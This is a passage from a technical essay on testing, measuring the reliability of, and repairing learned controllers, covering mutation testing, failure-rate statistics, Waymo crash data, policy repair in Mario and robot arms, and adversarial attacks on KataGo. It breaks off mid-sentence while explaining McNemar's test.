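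Many of the 48 types are poor settings rather than coding errors, such as a discount rate so low that the landing bonus barely affects the lander's behavior. The training program does what the developer specified. Calling such a setting a fault is reasonable if a fault is whatever people judge to have caused the failure, but then a "faulty" setting may differ from a good one only by degree.

Thomas and colleagues derived 15 kinds of mutation from the taxonomy and built eight of them, which change settings such as the discount rate, the length of training and the number of random actions before learning starts. Most of the others need custom code for each task. How to make a reward sparse, for instance, depends on how the task calculates its reward.

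### Detecting a mutant when training is random

A mutant of the February function gives the same answers every time it runs, so one failed test is enough to detect it. But two policies trained with identical settings can differ by chance, so a difference between the original and a mutant may not be caused by the planted mistake.

muPRL deals with this by training ten originals and ten mutants in pairs. Both policies in a pair use the same random seed and practise on the same sequence of starting situations. The tool then runs both on the suite, counts their successes and failures, and applies Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such a large difference would be if the two policies were equally good. The pair counts as detected if this probability is below 5%.

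For example, suppose a suite has 50 starts and the original policy fails from two of them. If the mutant fails from ten, the probability is about 3% and the pair counts as detected. If the mutant fails from six, the probability is about 27% and the pair doesn't count, even though the mutant fails three times as often as the original.

muPRL leaves out pairs in which the original fails more often than the mutant, and it counts a mutation as detected if it is detected in at least half of the remaining pairs. This creates a bias when training is very erratic, because after a harmless change some mutants would do better than their originals and others worse by chance, and muPRL would keep the pairs in which the mutant did worse. Comparing originals with other originals trained from different seeds would show how often this happens.

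The tool also removes mutants that would make the score less informative. It treats a mutant as equivalent to the original if even the starts used in training reveal no difference, and as too easy to detect if it fails from more than 90% of the training starts that the original handles.

Thomas and colleagues checked whether muPRL could distinguish a weak test suite from a strong one. For the weak suite, they generated 200 random starts and kept the 50 that the original policy handled most easily. For the strong suite, they trained a network to predict where each mutant would fail and used it to choose 100 difficult starts. The table shows the average mutation scores for different tasks and training algorithms.

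| Task | Training algorithm | Weak suite | Strong suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Pole on cart | PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Lander | DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Lander | PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking | SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking | TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Humanoid | TQC | 5% | 10% |

In the lander experiments, passing the weak test suite did not show that a policy was fully trained. Thomas and colleagues created mutants by cutting PPO training short. The weak suite, which consisted of 50 comfortable starts, detected none of these mutants, while the strong suite detected 70%.

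RLMutation, an earlier tool, hardly distinguished between the two suites. On the pole and lander tasks, both detected at least 82% of its mutants, so a weak suite could get a high score.

However, this comparison was easy for muPRL. The strong suite had twice as many starts as the weak one, which makes Fisher's test more likely to detect a given difference. Thomas and colleagues also chose those starts by predicting the failures of the same mutants they wanted to detect, and they filled the weak suite with the easiest starts they could find. A useful measure should separate two such suites, but engineers usually have to choose between suites that are much more alike.

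The humanoid results are also less impressive than Thomas and colleagues suggest. They measure sensitivity as the gap between the strong and weak suites' scores, divided by the strong suite's score. The humanoid trained with SAC gets a perfect 1.0 because the weak suite detected no mutants, even though the strong suite missed 83% of them.

Even a high score is indirect evidence about the policy an engineer wants to use. A mutant of the February function differs from the original in one place, but a mutant policy comes from a separate training run, so all its parameters may differ. Detecting the mutant policy shows that the suite can detect the effects of a bad training setting, but the policy in use may have a different weakness, such as the steep left tilt. Mutant policies also take much more computation to produce. The experiments needed about 1,700, each with its own training run, whereas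 a tool can produce a mutant of the February function by changing one character.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

Someone deciding whether to rely on the lander mainly wants to know how often it will crash. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The failure rate at which this chance drops to 5% satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

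n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a controller passes all n independent test runs, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the failure rate and (1 − p)^n is the probability that all n runs pass. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, n runs would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

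| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

The first two rows use the exact formula because 3/n is slightly too high for small n. Each Mario test had ten runs, and even if all ten were clean, Mario could still die in a quarter of attempts. Even after 1,000 clean runs, formal verification may still find a failure, as it did for a controller discussed later.

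The lander test described earlier allowed at most 5% of 50 runs to be unsafe, and the policy met this limit with one crash. By the same kind of calculation, its true crash rate could be as high as 9%. Even 50 clean runs would not have established a rate below 5%, which takes 59 clean runs.

Three million runs of 30 seconds each take nearly three years on one computer, or about 25 hours on a thousand. That many runs is practical for a company with a good simulator but not for a laboratory with one robot.

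The rule assumes that the runs are independent, so 50 identical runs from one seed count as a single run. It also assumes that each kind of start is as common in testing as it will be in use. If strong pushes are common on the real landing site and rare in the simulator, a clean record in the simulator is weak evidence about the real crash rate. Finally, the rule assumes that the test oracle recognises every failure. If the oracle misses hard landings, the estimated failure rate will leave them out.

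Deep statistical model checking, which Mazouni and colleagues include in their review, automatically estimates how likely a learned policy is to meet a requirement, such as never hitting a wall. It runs the policy in a formal model of the task, checks each run against the requirement, and reports the estimate with its likely error. The estimate applies to a real vehicle only if the model is accurate. The method's developers tried it on a simplified racing game.

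### Correcting for tests that look for trouble

Most of the search methods in the previous section deliberately break the assumption about starts. On the lander, Prior Random Testing needed 70 runs on average to find a failure, while ordinary random testing needed 533. Treating one failure in 70 runs as the crash rate would overstate that rate nearly eightfold. Similarly, a 10% failure rate on boundary tests does not mean that the agent dies in 10% of games.

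Importance sampling can recover the real rate if the tester knows how much more often each start came up in testing than it would in use. Let P(x) be the probability of start x in normal use, q(x) its probability in the tests, and f(x) its failure probability. Then

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the tests, with each failure weighted by P(x)/q(x). The tester therefore adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs.

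Suppose hard pushes down and to the right make up 1% of normal starts, and a tester devotes 500 of 1,000 runs to them. The policy crashes in 100 of those runs and in none of the 500 ordinary ones, for a raw failure rate of 10%. Each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%. With 1,000 runs from randomly chosen normal starts, the tester would have seen about two crashes, and a typical error would have been about 70% of the true rate. Importance sampling reduces that error to about 9%, if all the crashes follow hard pushes.

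A single crash among the ordinary starts would have doubled the estimate, because each of them has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary runs without a crash show only that the policy fails in less than 0.6% of ordinary starts, a bound three times the estimated rate. Concentrating tests on known dangers gives a precise failure rate for those dangers but does little to rule out others.

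The tester also needs to know q(x), which is easy when the tester decides in advance to use half the runs for hard pushes, but difficult with a fuzzer, which chooses each start based on the results of earlier runs. If the tests exclude some starts completely, no weighting can show how often the policy fails there.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Some systems must fail so rarely that no realistic number of tests could show that they meet the requirement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This limit is more reasonable than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

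Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an observer should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If λ is the number of failures per hour, the chance of t₀ clean hours is e^(−λt₀). An observer who considered every value of λ equally plausible beforehand should then believe that the program will survive another t hours with probability

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting another 10⁹ hours, it must have run for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

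An observer with good reasons for confidence can start from a more favourable belief about a system's reliability. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who can test for only 10³ hours, and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for 10⁶ hours without failure, must essentially have believed it was that reliable before testing. A good record with the same development method adds little confidence. If the method has succeeded on all ten previous projects and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success on the next is 11/12, or 92%.

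Testing and fixing becomes less productive over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. After 40 failures in one command and control system, testing had taken 22 times as long as the average time between failures it had achieved. After 130 failures, it had taken 70 times as long. Each fix may also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that confidence after a fix requires a long run without failures caused by that fix. This is a serious difficulty for a policy, because one adjustment can change its behaviour in many states.

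Littlewood and Strigini write that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes too great. Engineers therefore cannot test a program under extreme stress, as they would a bridge, and infer that it is safe in normal conditions. A policy may be easier to assess in this respect. The lander, for example, does have an identifiable stress, the strength of the initial push. But it also fails from isolated easier starts, so passing the hardest tests does not guarantee that it will pass the others.

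Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software, for example by adding a separate safety mechanism. They cite British nuclear power guidelines under which engineers may never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure.

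### Waymo's driverless miles

There is far more evidence from real use for Waymo's robotaxis than for most learned controllers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. That is 82% below the estimated rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers.

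An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found a large reduction, with 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers had to decide which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police, and they kept only 22% of the 736 crashes that companies had reported as happening while the automation was driving. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

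The rule of three also works for miles driven, if crashes happen at a steady rate. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, which puts their rate there below about 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. They also had none in Atlanta, but they drove only 8.6 million miles there, which puts the rate below 0.35. The human rate there is 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone is too short to show that the cars cause fewer serious crashes than people do.

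These miles come from real use, so they meet a condition that simulator tests often fail. But they apply only to the kinds of driving the cars did. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the company's main cities get little snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A low crash rate on city streets had not ruled out this weakness, and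 a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anything does not add to the crash rate.

The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo assesses whether each release candidate is safe enough before deployment, and uses the crash statistics only as a later check on that process.

There is much less evidence about any single version. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. If one version controlled every car for a month, it would drive about 17 million miles. At the overall rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes, compared with 64 at the human rate, so a month would be enough to show that a version had become as dangerous as an average driver. A version 30% worse than its predecessor would have about 15 injury crashes, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

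Serious crashes are too rare for a month of driving to show much about their rate. A month without one would put the rate below about 0.18 per million miles, barely under the human figure of 0.21. Waymo's overall rate is about 0.01. To support that figure on its own record, a single version would need to drive about 300 million miles without a serious crash, which is more than the fleet has driven in its history. Miles driven by earlier versions can make up the difference only if the new version handles the same situations at least as well.

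## Repairing a controller by further training

After a test exposes an avoidable failure, an engineer has to decide what to change. This was easy for the faulty February function, because the mistake was in one readable line. No such line explains the lander's crash, which could have been caused by the reward, the training flights or the training program.

The right repair depends on the cause of the failure. If the training flights never included steep tilts, adding them should help. If the reward is wrong, further training will produce the same fast, hard landings, because they still earn more points.

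Most methods for repairing policies do not address this question. They find the moment when a run went wrong, collect examples of better behaviour around that moment and train the policy further on those examples.

### Finding where a run went wrong

A failure may become visible long after the action that caused it. A robot arm that grips a cup badly may not drop it until ten seconds later, above the shelf. Training the policy on better ways to approach the shelf would not fix the grip.

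One way to find the mistake is to track an estimate of how well the run is going. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, trained a second network to estimate V(s), the return to expect from state s. Their robot plans its actions in short sequences of H steps, and for each sequence in a failed run they calculate

ΔV = V(s at step t + H) − V(s at step t)

The rewards in the tasks are negative until the robot finishes, so V normally rises as the robot gets closer to success. If V goes from −40 to −30, then to −20, and then to −45, the third sequence lowered it by 25, so the method attributes the failure to that sequence. In one run, it attributed the failure to the moment when the gripper touched a can and pushed it away.

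Hao and colleagues then train the policy for a few seconds to prefer other actions in those states, and the robot tries again without anyone resetting the scene. In a set of simulated tests with up to five attempts each, the robot succeeded 74.9% of the time when they blamed only the sequences with the largest falls and 72.0% when they blamed the whole run. The difference is not much larger than the variation between repeats, so it is weak evidence that finding the exact moment helps.

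Their main result is also weaker than it looks, because the original policy had only one attempt at each task. Success in simulation rose by an average of 17.6 percentage points over that policy, but letting it try again, with no learning, accounts for about 12 of those points.

When they trained the policy only to avoid the blamed actions, without showing it better ones, its success rate fell to 61.3%, below the 68.3% that an unchanged policy achieved by trying again. A repair apparently needs examples of what to do as well as what to avoid.

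The estimate of V may also fall too late. If the network cannot distinguish a loose grip from a firm one, V will stay high until the cup slips. *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs, to compare recordings of failed and successful runs and choose a "causal frame", a point at or before the faulty step. If the robot drops an object while placing it because the grasp was unstable, the agent can choose a point before the grasp. It then writes a program that tries to finish the task from there. If the program succeeds, the failure was still avoidable at that point. Success doesn't prove that the agent found the right mistake, because a good enough program might also have rescued the run from a later point.

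Engineers may know when the policy made a mistake but not why. Dan (2026), in *ROBODX*, tested how well AI models can infer a cause from behaviour alone, without seeing the code. The robots ran ordinary navigation software in which Dan had planted one or two faults, and the models chose from a list of possible causes. Claude Opus 5.5 named both faults in only 10 of the 50 tasks that had two.

In a further experiment, Dan gave four models measurements that, according to a simulator, only the true cause would produce. They chose the right cause in 27 to 38 of 94 tasks. When Dan also gave them the simulator's results for every possible cause, they got 89 to 94 right. The models could match a cause to its effects but could not reliably predict those effects.

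Much like these models, an engineer with a faulty policy cannot easily predict how the lander would fly with a different reward. To find out, the engineer usually has to train another policy with that reward, and repeat the training several times because results vary by chance. Training the existing policy further on better examples takes less computation, even if nobody has established the cause of the fault.

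### How the repair algorithm works

Tappler and colleagues' 2024 repair method starts with their boundary-state tests, in which the policy takes control of Mario just before a danger. These tests show where the policy fails. The method then needs examples of how to get past those places safely.

A fuzzing program produces the examples. It starts with the reference trace, the successful run that the search already found, and keeps a population of 100 action sequences. It inserts, replaces and removes actions, and joins the beginning of one sequence to the end of another. Sequences score well if they earn a high reward and reach new states. After 50 rounds (5,000 episodes), the program has collected varied runs that finish the level, without anyone having to play the game.

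In outline, the repair works like this:

```
failing  = boundary states where the policy failed
examples = steps from successful runs near those states
recent   = steps recorded while running the faulty policy

for 200,000 updates:
    raise the share of examples slowly from 0 to 1/2
    draw 32 steps from examples and recent in that ratio
    adjust the network

for 5,000 episodes:
    run the policy and add its steps to recent
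    adjust the network on half examples, half recent

rerun the tests
if any fail, repeat with the old and new failing states
```

In Mario, "near" means within a horizontal distance equal to the number of steps in a test multiplied by the average distance Mario covers in one step. If a test lasts 40 steps and Mario moves an average of 3 units per step, the method takes examples from up to 120 units on either side of the failing state. These examples therefore include the approach to the danger, which matters if a jump needs a run-up.

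The lists `examples` and `recent` are replay buffers, stores of recorded steps from which a training program draws random batches. The `recent` buffer holds 20,000 steps and discards the oldest when it is full. The method keeps the examples in a separate buffer and never discards them, because routine steps would soon push them out of a shared one.

The share of examples rises slowly because a sudden switch to unfamiliar training data could change the policy's behaviour throughout the level. Examples make up 4 of the 32 steps in each batch after 50,000 updates, and 16 by the end of the first stage. The rest come from the policy's own runs, which keeps the training data similar to what the policy trained on before.

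Each update reduces a weighted sum of errors. Some of these measure how far the network's values are from the Bellman equation. Another applies only to the examples and favours the action that the successful run took. In deep Q-learning from demonstrations, the training method that Tappler and colleagues adapted, it has the form

J = max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

Here a* is the action in the example, and the maximum is taken over all actions a. The margin m(a) is zero for a* and a fixed positive number for every other action. Suppose that number is 0.8 and the example shows a jump at the edge of a pit, where the network assigns a value of 5.0 to running and 4.6 to jumping. The error is 5.8 − 4.6 = 1.2, and it reaches zero only when the value of jumping is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action.

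This term can be harmful when several actions are equally good, because it discourages every action that the example did not use. Tappler and colleagues reduced its weight from 1 to 0.1 for repairs so that the policy would change gradually. The algorithm does not guarantee that behaviour elsewhere stays the same, so it ends by rerunning all the tests.

Tappler and colleagues claim to be the first to discuss such repairs, but this holds only if "repair" is defined narrowly. In DAgger, a method Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, an expert supplies the right actions for states that an imperfect policy has reached, and training continues on the enlarged set of examples. DAgger is an imitation learning method, so it does not directly contradict the claim.

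A closer precedent is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its training has included positions from a known attack since December 2022, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025). KataGo's reinforcement learning policy has thus been trained further on a weakness that testing had exposed. The newer part of Tappler and colleagues' work is that a program finds the failures, produces the corrections and checks the result.

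### Mario and the lava rooms

For each of two Mario levels, Tappler and colleagues repaired an agent twice after it had trained for 15,000 episodes. Producing the examples took 5,000 episodes, and the two repairs together took another 10,000. For comparison, they gave the same agent 15,000 more episodes of ordinary training, so both versions used 30,000 episodes in total. They repeated each procedure five times.

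Level 3 has many pits, and the search produced 31 tests for it. Ordinary training had made little progress there, and the extra 15,000 episodes improved neither reward nor safety. The first repair brought test failures close to zero, but the reward remained low because the policy kept failing at a point that no test covered.

Tappler and colleagues found this point from the length of the episodes. For the second repair, they added examples from around it, restored the full weight on imitating the examples and raised the number of initial updates to 500,000. The reward then rose above that of agents that had learned from successful runs from the start, and test failures stayed low. However, people had to notice the problem and choose new settings for this second repair, so the automatic procedure did not solve Level 3 by itself.

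Level 4 had 16 tests, and the original agent already earned a good reward there. Further ordinary training sometimes made the agent less safe, even though it lost points for dying. The first repair also made overall safety worse. It fixed most tests that the original agent had failed, but it changed the policy considerably and caused other tests to fail. An engineer who reran only the original failures would have missed the new ones. The second repair used both the old and the new failing states and fixed most of the problems, although one test still failed in three of the five repeats.

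These repairs worked better than more ordinary training, but the comparison doesn't show why. Only the repaired agents had examples of successful play, and examples from the whole level might have worked as well as examples from near the failures. This is plausible because, in a separate experiment, agents that learned from such examples from the start made good progress on Levels 2 and 3, where ordinary agents hardly improved. A third group of agents, trained further on examples from the whole level, would have settled the question.

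The budgets were also equal only in number of episodes. Each repair included at least 200,000 updates on stored steps before the policy played any new episodes, and ordinary training had no such stage.

Tappler and colleagues also repaired an agent that crosses three rooms on a grid, opening doors and avoiding lava. They report that the share of failed tests fell from 0.16 before the repair to an average of 0.0062 after it, a 26-fold improvement. But the axis on their chart of these results ends at 0.03, too low to show 0.16. The first figure may be a misprint for 0.016, which would make the improvement about 2.6-fold. They also call a standard deviation of 0.013 between repeats of the ordinary training exceptionally high, which makes more sense if the first figure is 0.016 than if it is 0.16.

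With either figure, the repair reduced failures and ordinary training did not. The repaired agent also reached the goal in fewer steps.

### Scoring a repair on the tests that guided it

In these experiments, the tests that selected the examples also measured the result. The same practice causes trouble in ordinary software, where some tools generate patches automatically and accept any patch that passes the tests. For the February function, such a tool could add these lines at the top:

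```python
if year == 2000:
    return 29
```

The patched function passes the tests for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, but gives the wrong answer for 1600 and 2400. Researchers call this overfitting, because the patch fits the tests but not the rule they were meant to check.

A policy network can't contain an explicit exception like this, but training can have a similar effect, because the network may learn the right actions only close to the failing states. In Level 3, the first repair produced a policy that passed nearly every test but still could not complete the level.

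Tappler and colleagues had some protection against overfitting. The random actions in their tests take Mario into slightly different states each time, and the reward for whole episodes revealed the problem in Level 3. A stricter check would keep some boundary states out of the repair. For example, an engineer could use 20 of the 31 tests to select examples and the other 11 to score the repaired policy. If the policy improved only on the first group, it would have learned to handle particular places in the level rather than to cross pits in general. The drawback is that the repair would include no examples of some known dangers until after the check.

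An incomplete repair can pass even hidden tests, as Dan found when AI models repaired the navigation software with access to its code. In one task, one fault made the robot steer back towards its route ten times too weakly, and another removed a speed limit that slowed it down in turns. The weak steering alone caused failures in 6 of 21 hidden scenarios, and the two faults together in 16. The missing speed limit alone caused none, because a robot that steers properly turns quickly enough without it. A repair that fixed only the steering would therefore pass all 21 scenarios.

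Claude Opus 5.5 corrected the steering but left out the speed limit, and the repair still passed every hidden check. Across 50 tasks with two faults, 49 of its repairs passed, but only 17 of those removed both faults. The low count is partly a matter of definition, because 18 of the 32 remaining faults were settings whose correct values the model could not look up in the documentation.

Dan could count the remaining faults because the original, correct code was available for comparison. Nobody has a correct version of the lander's network, so an engineer can look for remaining faults only by running more tests, preferably ones that were not used in the repair.

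### Retraining robots on their own failures

In 2026, researchers applied similar loops to much larger policies for robot arms. These policies, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and output the arm's movements.

In Teng and colleagues' system, the coding agent sorts failed runs into groups that appear to share a cause and writes a repair program for each group. It tries each program on one failure, then two more, then the rest, and revises the program whenever it fails. The successful runs become training examples. After training, the policy works without the agent or its programs.

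The table gives success rates in simulation over 50 runs per task. These runs used different random seeds from the ones used to collect the repair data, so the controllers were not tested on the same starting conditions that guided the repair.

| Set of tasks | Original policy | Trained further on its own successes | Trained on repaired failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
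| MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Three RoboCasa tasks | 0% | Not possible | 30.0% |

The third column is a better baseline than the original policy because it shows how much further training helps without corrections. A policy's successful runs contain few examples of recovering from problems, and on the RoboCasa tasks the original policy had no successful runs.

Teng and colleagues also counted different kinds of failure on three tasks. In the moka pot task, misalignment with a handle caused 22% of runs to fail before the repair and none after it. But failures from obstruction on the way to the second pot fell only from 10% to 8%. They attribute the small drop to the policy's difficulty with long tasks.

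A simpler explanation may be that more runs now reach the second pot. If each failed run counts once, at least 30% of the original runs failed at the first pot. The obstruction therefore affected at least one in seven of the runs that reached the second pot, compared with about one in twelve after the repair. When a repair removes an early failure, later failures can seem more persistent than they are.

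In the experiment on preparing the examples, Teng and colleagues trained a policy directly on the program's successful runs, and it succeeded in 0% of its tests. It probably failed because the program moves very smoothly and repeats nearly the same path each time, so the policy, like the network that copied a careful lander pilot, never learned to recover from small mistakes.

Adding small disturbances to the program's movements, and keeping only the runs that still succeeded, raised the success rate to 81%. Removing moments when the arm stood still raised it to 89%, and leaving out runs that differed too much from the policy's usual movements raised it to 95%. A correct demonstration can therefore be poor training material, and checking only whether the program succeeded will not reveal this.

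These experiments took place entirely in simulation, where the agent can easily return to a chosen moment. On a physical robot, someone would have to reset the scene and replay the earlier movements before every repair attempt.

Rui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement*, avoid the replay by correcting a physical robot during the run. They first teach it short skills separately, such as opening a drawer or picking up a sponge. While the main policy is running, a detector estimates whether its next movements will lead to failure. If the detector predicts failure, the robot stops and Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses a skill based on the scene. The skill starts from the robot's current position, and the main policy resumes if the correction works.

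A correction goes into the training data only if it succeeds and the run ends in success. The data excludes the movements that led to the trouble, because the policy would learn to repeat them. Each round of training uses the original demonstrations and all corrections so far.

Rui and colleagues compared this with training the policy on an equal amount of new human demonstrations of the whole task. Both policies worked without help during testing.

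| Task | Measure | More human demonstrations | Corrections at failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking three cubes | Complete successes | 24 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Putting tape in a drawer | Complete successes | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Preparing coffee | Average progress | 46% | 71% |
| Sweeping blocks | Average progress | 63% | 84% |

The differences on the first two tasks are small enough to be due to chance. Those on coffee and sweeping are much larger and suggest that examples from a policy's own failures improve it more than the same amount of ordinary demonstration. But each method had only one training run per task, and the table gives the best of each run's last three evaluations, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

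The loop can also help a policy that never succeeds. The original drawer policy failed in all 20 attempts, and after one round of corrections it succeeded in 7 of 20. DSRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewarded only complete successes, never succeeded in more than 2 of 20.

The detector was right in 71% to 83% of cases, depending on the task, and Gemini judged correctly whether a run had succeeded in 90% to 95%, so some failed runs may have contributed training examples. A chosen skill fixed the problem in 70% to 77% of the failures that the detector had correctly flagged. Rui and colleagues calculate that three attempts should fix at least 97%, but this assumes that each attempt is as likely to succeed as the one before. A failed grasp may knock the object over or push it out of reach, making the next attempt less likely to succeed.

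### Go programs and attackers that adapt

A Go program is harder to repair than a robot's controller because an opponent can adapt to the repair, while a robot's surroundings usually do not. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and normally plays far better than people. It combines a policy network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits" per move.

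Researchers had trained an attacking program that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. It won with a cyclic attack, in which the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe until the attacker can capture it. People can learn to recognise the attack and explain it to a beginner.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions based on the attack, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. After this training, the original attacker no longer won any games. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired networks. They also ran their own repair, in which a copy of KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table shows the attackers' results.

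| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

The "gift" attack exposed a new kind of failure. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and the new cyclic attack to the training data in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues still found another cyclic attack that beat the May network.

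The nine-round version's training was much more varied, with 18% of games played against the latest attacker. With enough search, it lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the repaired version, and this attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits.

The repairs had some effect. That attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against the December 2023 network, the attackers also won less often when KataGo searched more. Attacks could still succeed, but they had become harder to find and less reliable.

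A person sees these cyclic attacks as variations on one idea and can defend against one about as easily as another. The network seems to have learned the variations in its training data without learning the idea. The Mario repairs carry the same risk, since examples near one pit may not teach a policy how to cross a pit of a different shape. Rerunning the old failures cannot reveal this, so a tester has to run a new search for failures against the repaired policy, as Tseng and colleagues did.

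The win rates are more relevant to a controller that someone may deliberately try to defeat, such as one in a car that other drivers can trick into stopping, than to a robot in normal use. They do not measure how often a repaired robot would fail in normal use, because disturbances such as wind and loose cups are not chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

KataGo has continued to develop since these experiments. In July 2026, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat it two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He had a two-stone handicap in the second game, which he won by 4.5 points after 290 moves (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He apparently won by ordinary play, so the match is no evidence about whether the cyclic weakness remains.

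The release notes for KataGo version 1.16.5, from May 2026, list no work on the weakness, but they cover the program and not the networks, which are trained separately. They do list experimental support for training transformers, a different kind of network. Switching to transformers may not be enough to fix the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go, and it lost 78% of its games against a cyclic attack, even at 65,536 visits.

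## Checking that an update has not broken what worked

A repair can break behaviour that used to be correct, as the first repair of the Mario agent did on Level 4. Programmers guard against this with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change. Rerunning all of them is safest, but a large program may have thousands, and a single robot test can take minutes. Programmers therefore look for ways to run fewer tests or see failures sooner.

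*Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang, Sun and Zheng, 2025) reviews 122 studies of ways to make retesting after a change more efficient. Some methods run the tests most likely to reveal a fault first. Others permanently remove tests that duplicate one another. A third group runs only the tests that a particular change could affect.

### Why programmers can skip tests

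Skipping tests is safe only if a change affects only part of the program. Suppose a program has 500 tests and only 12 use the February function. If someone edits that function, the other 488 tests still run the same code, so there is little reason to repeat them. A tool can find the 12 by recording which files each test uses.

Jiang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in autonomous systems. They studied robots and vehicles built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework that connects separate programs for perception, planning and control. A small edit to one program can affect all the others. For example, if a new perception program detects pedestrians a tenth of a second later, the car will brake later, even though nobody edited the planner or the brakes.

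Their argument concerns edits to code, and retraining a network makes the problem worse. The lander's network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an engineer who retrains it has no grounds for skipping any test.

*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applied file-based test selection to 48 updates of a robot's learned skills. The tool selected no tests when it tracked changes in the source code, because every version came from the same training program. Every update changed one of the files that store the networks' parameters, so the tool selected every test when it tracked those files instead.

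### Comparing two versions test by test

Suppose an engineer retrains the lander and reruns a suite of 1,000 tests. The old policy passed 920 and the new one passes 930, which looks like a small improvement. Matching the results test by test gives a less comfortable picture:

| | New policy passes | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy passes | 880 | 40 |
| Old policy fails | 50 | 30 |

The retraining fixed 50 tests and broke 40. These numbers can't be worked out from the totals alone, which are consistent with anything from 10 tests fixed and none broken to 80 fixed and 70 broken.

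McNemar's test checks whether the new policy is really better on the whole. It ignores the 910 tests whose results stayed the same. If the two policies were equally good, each of the other 90 would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other. With b broken tests and c fixed ones, the test calculates

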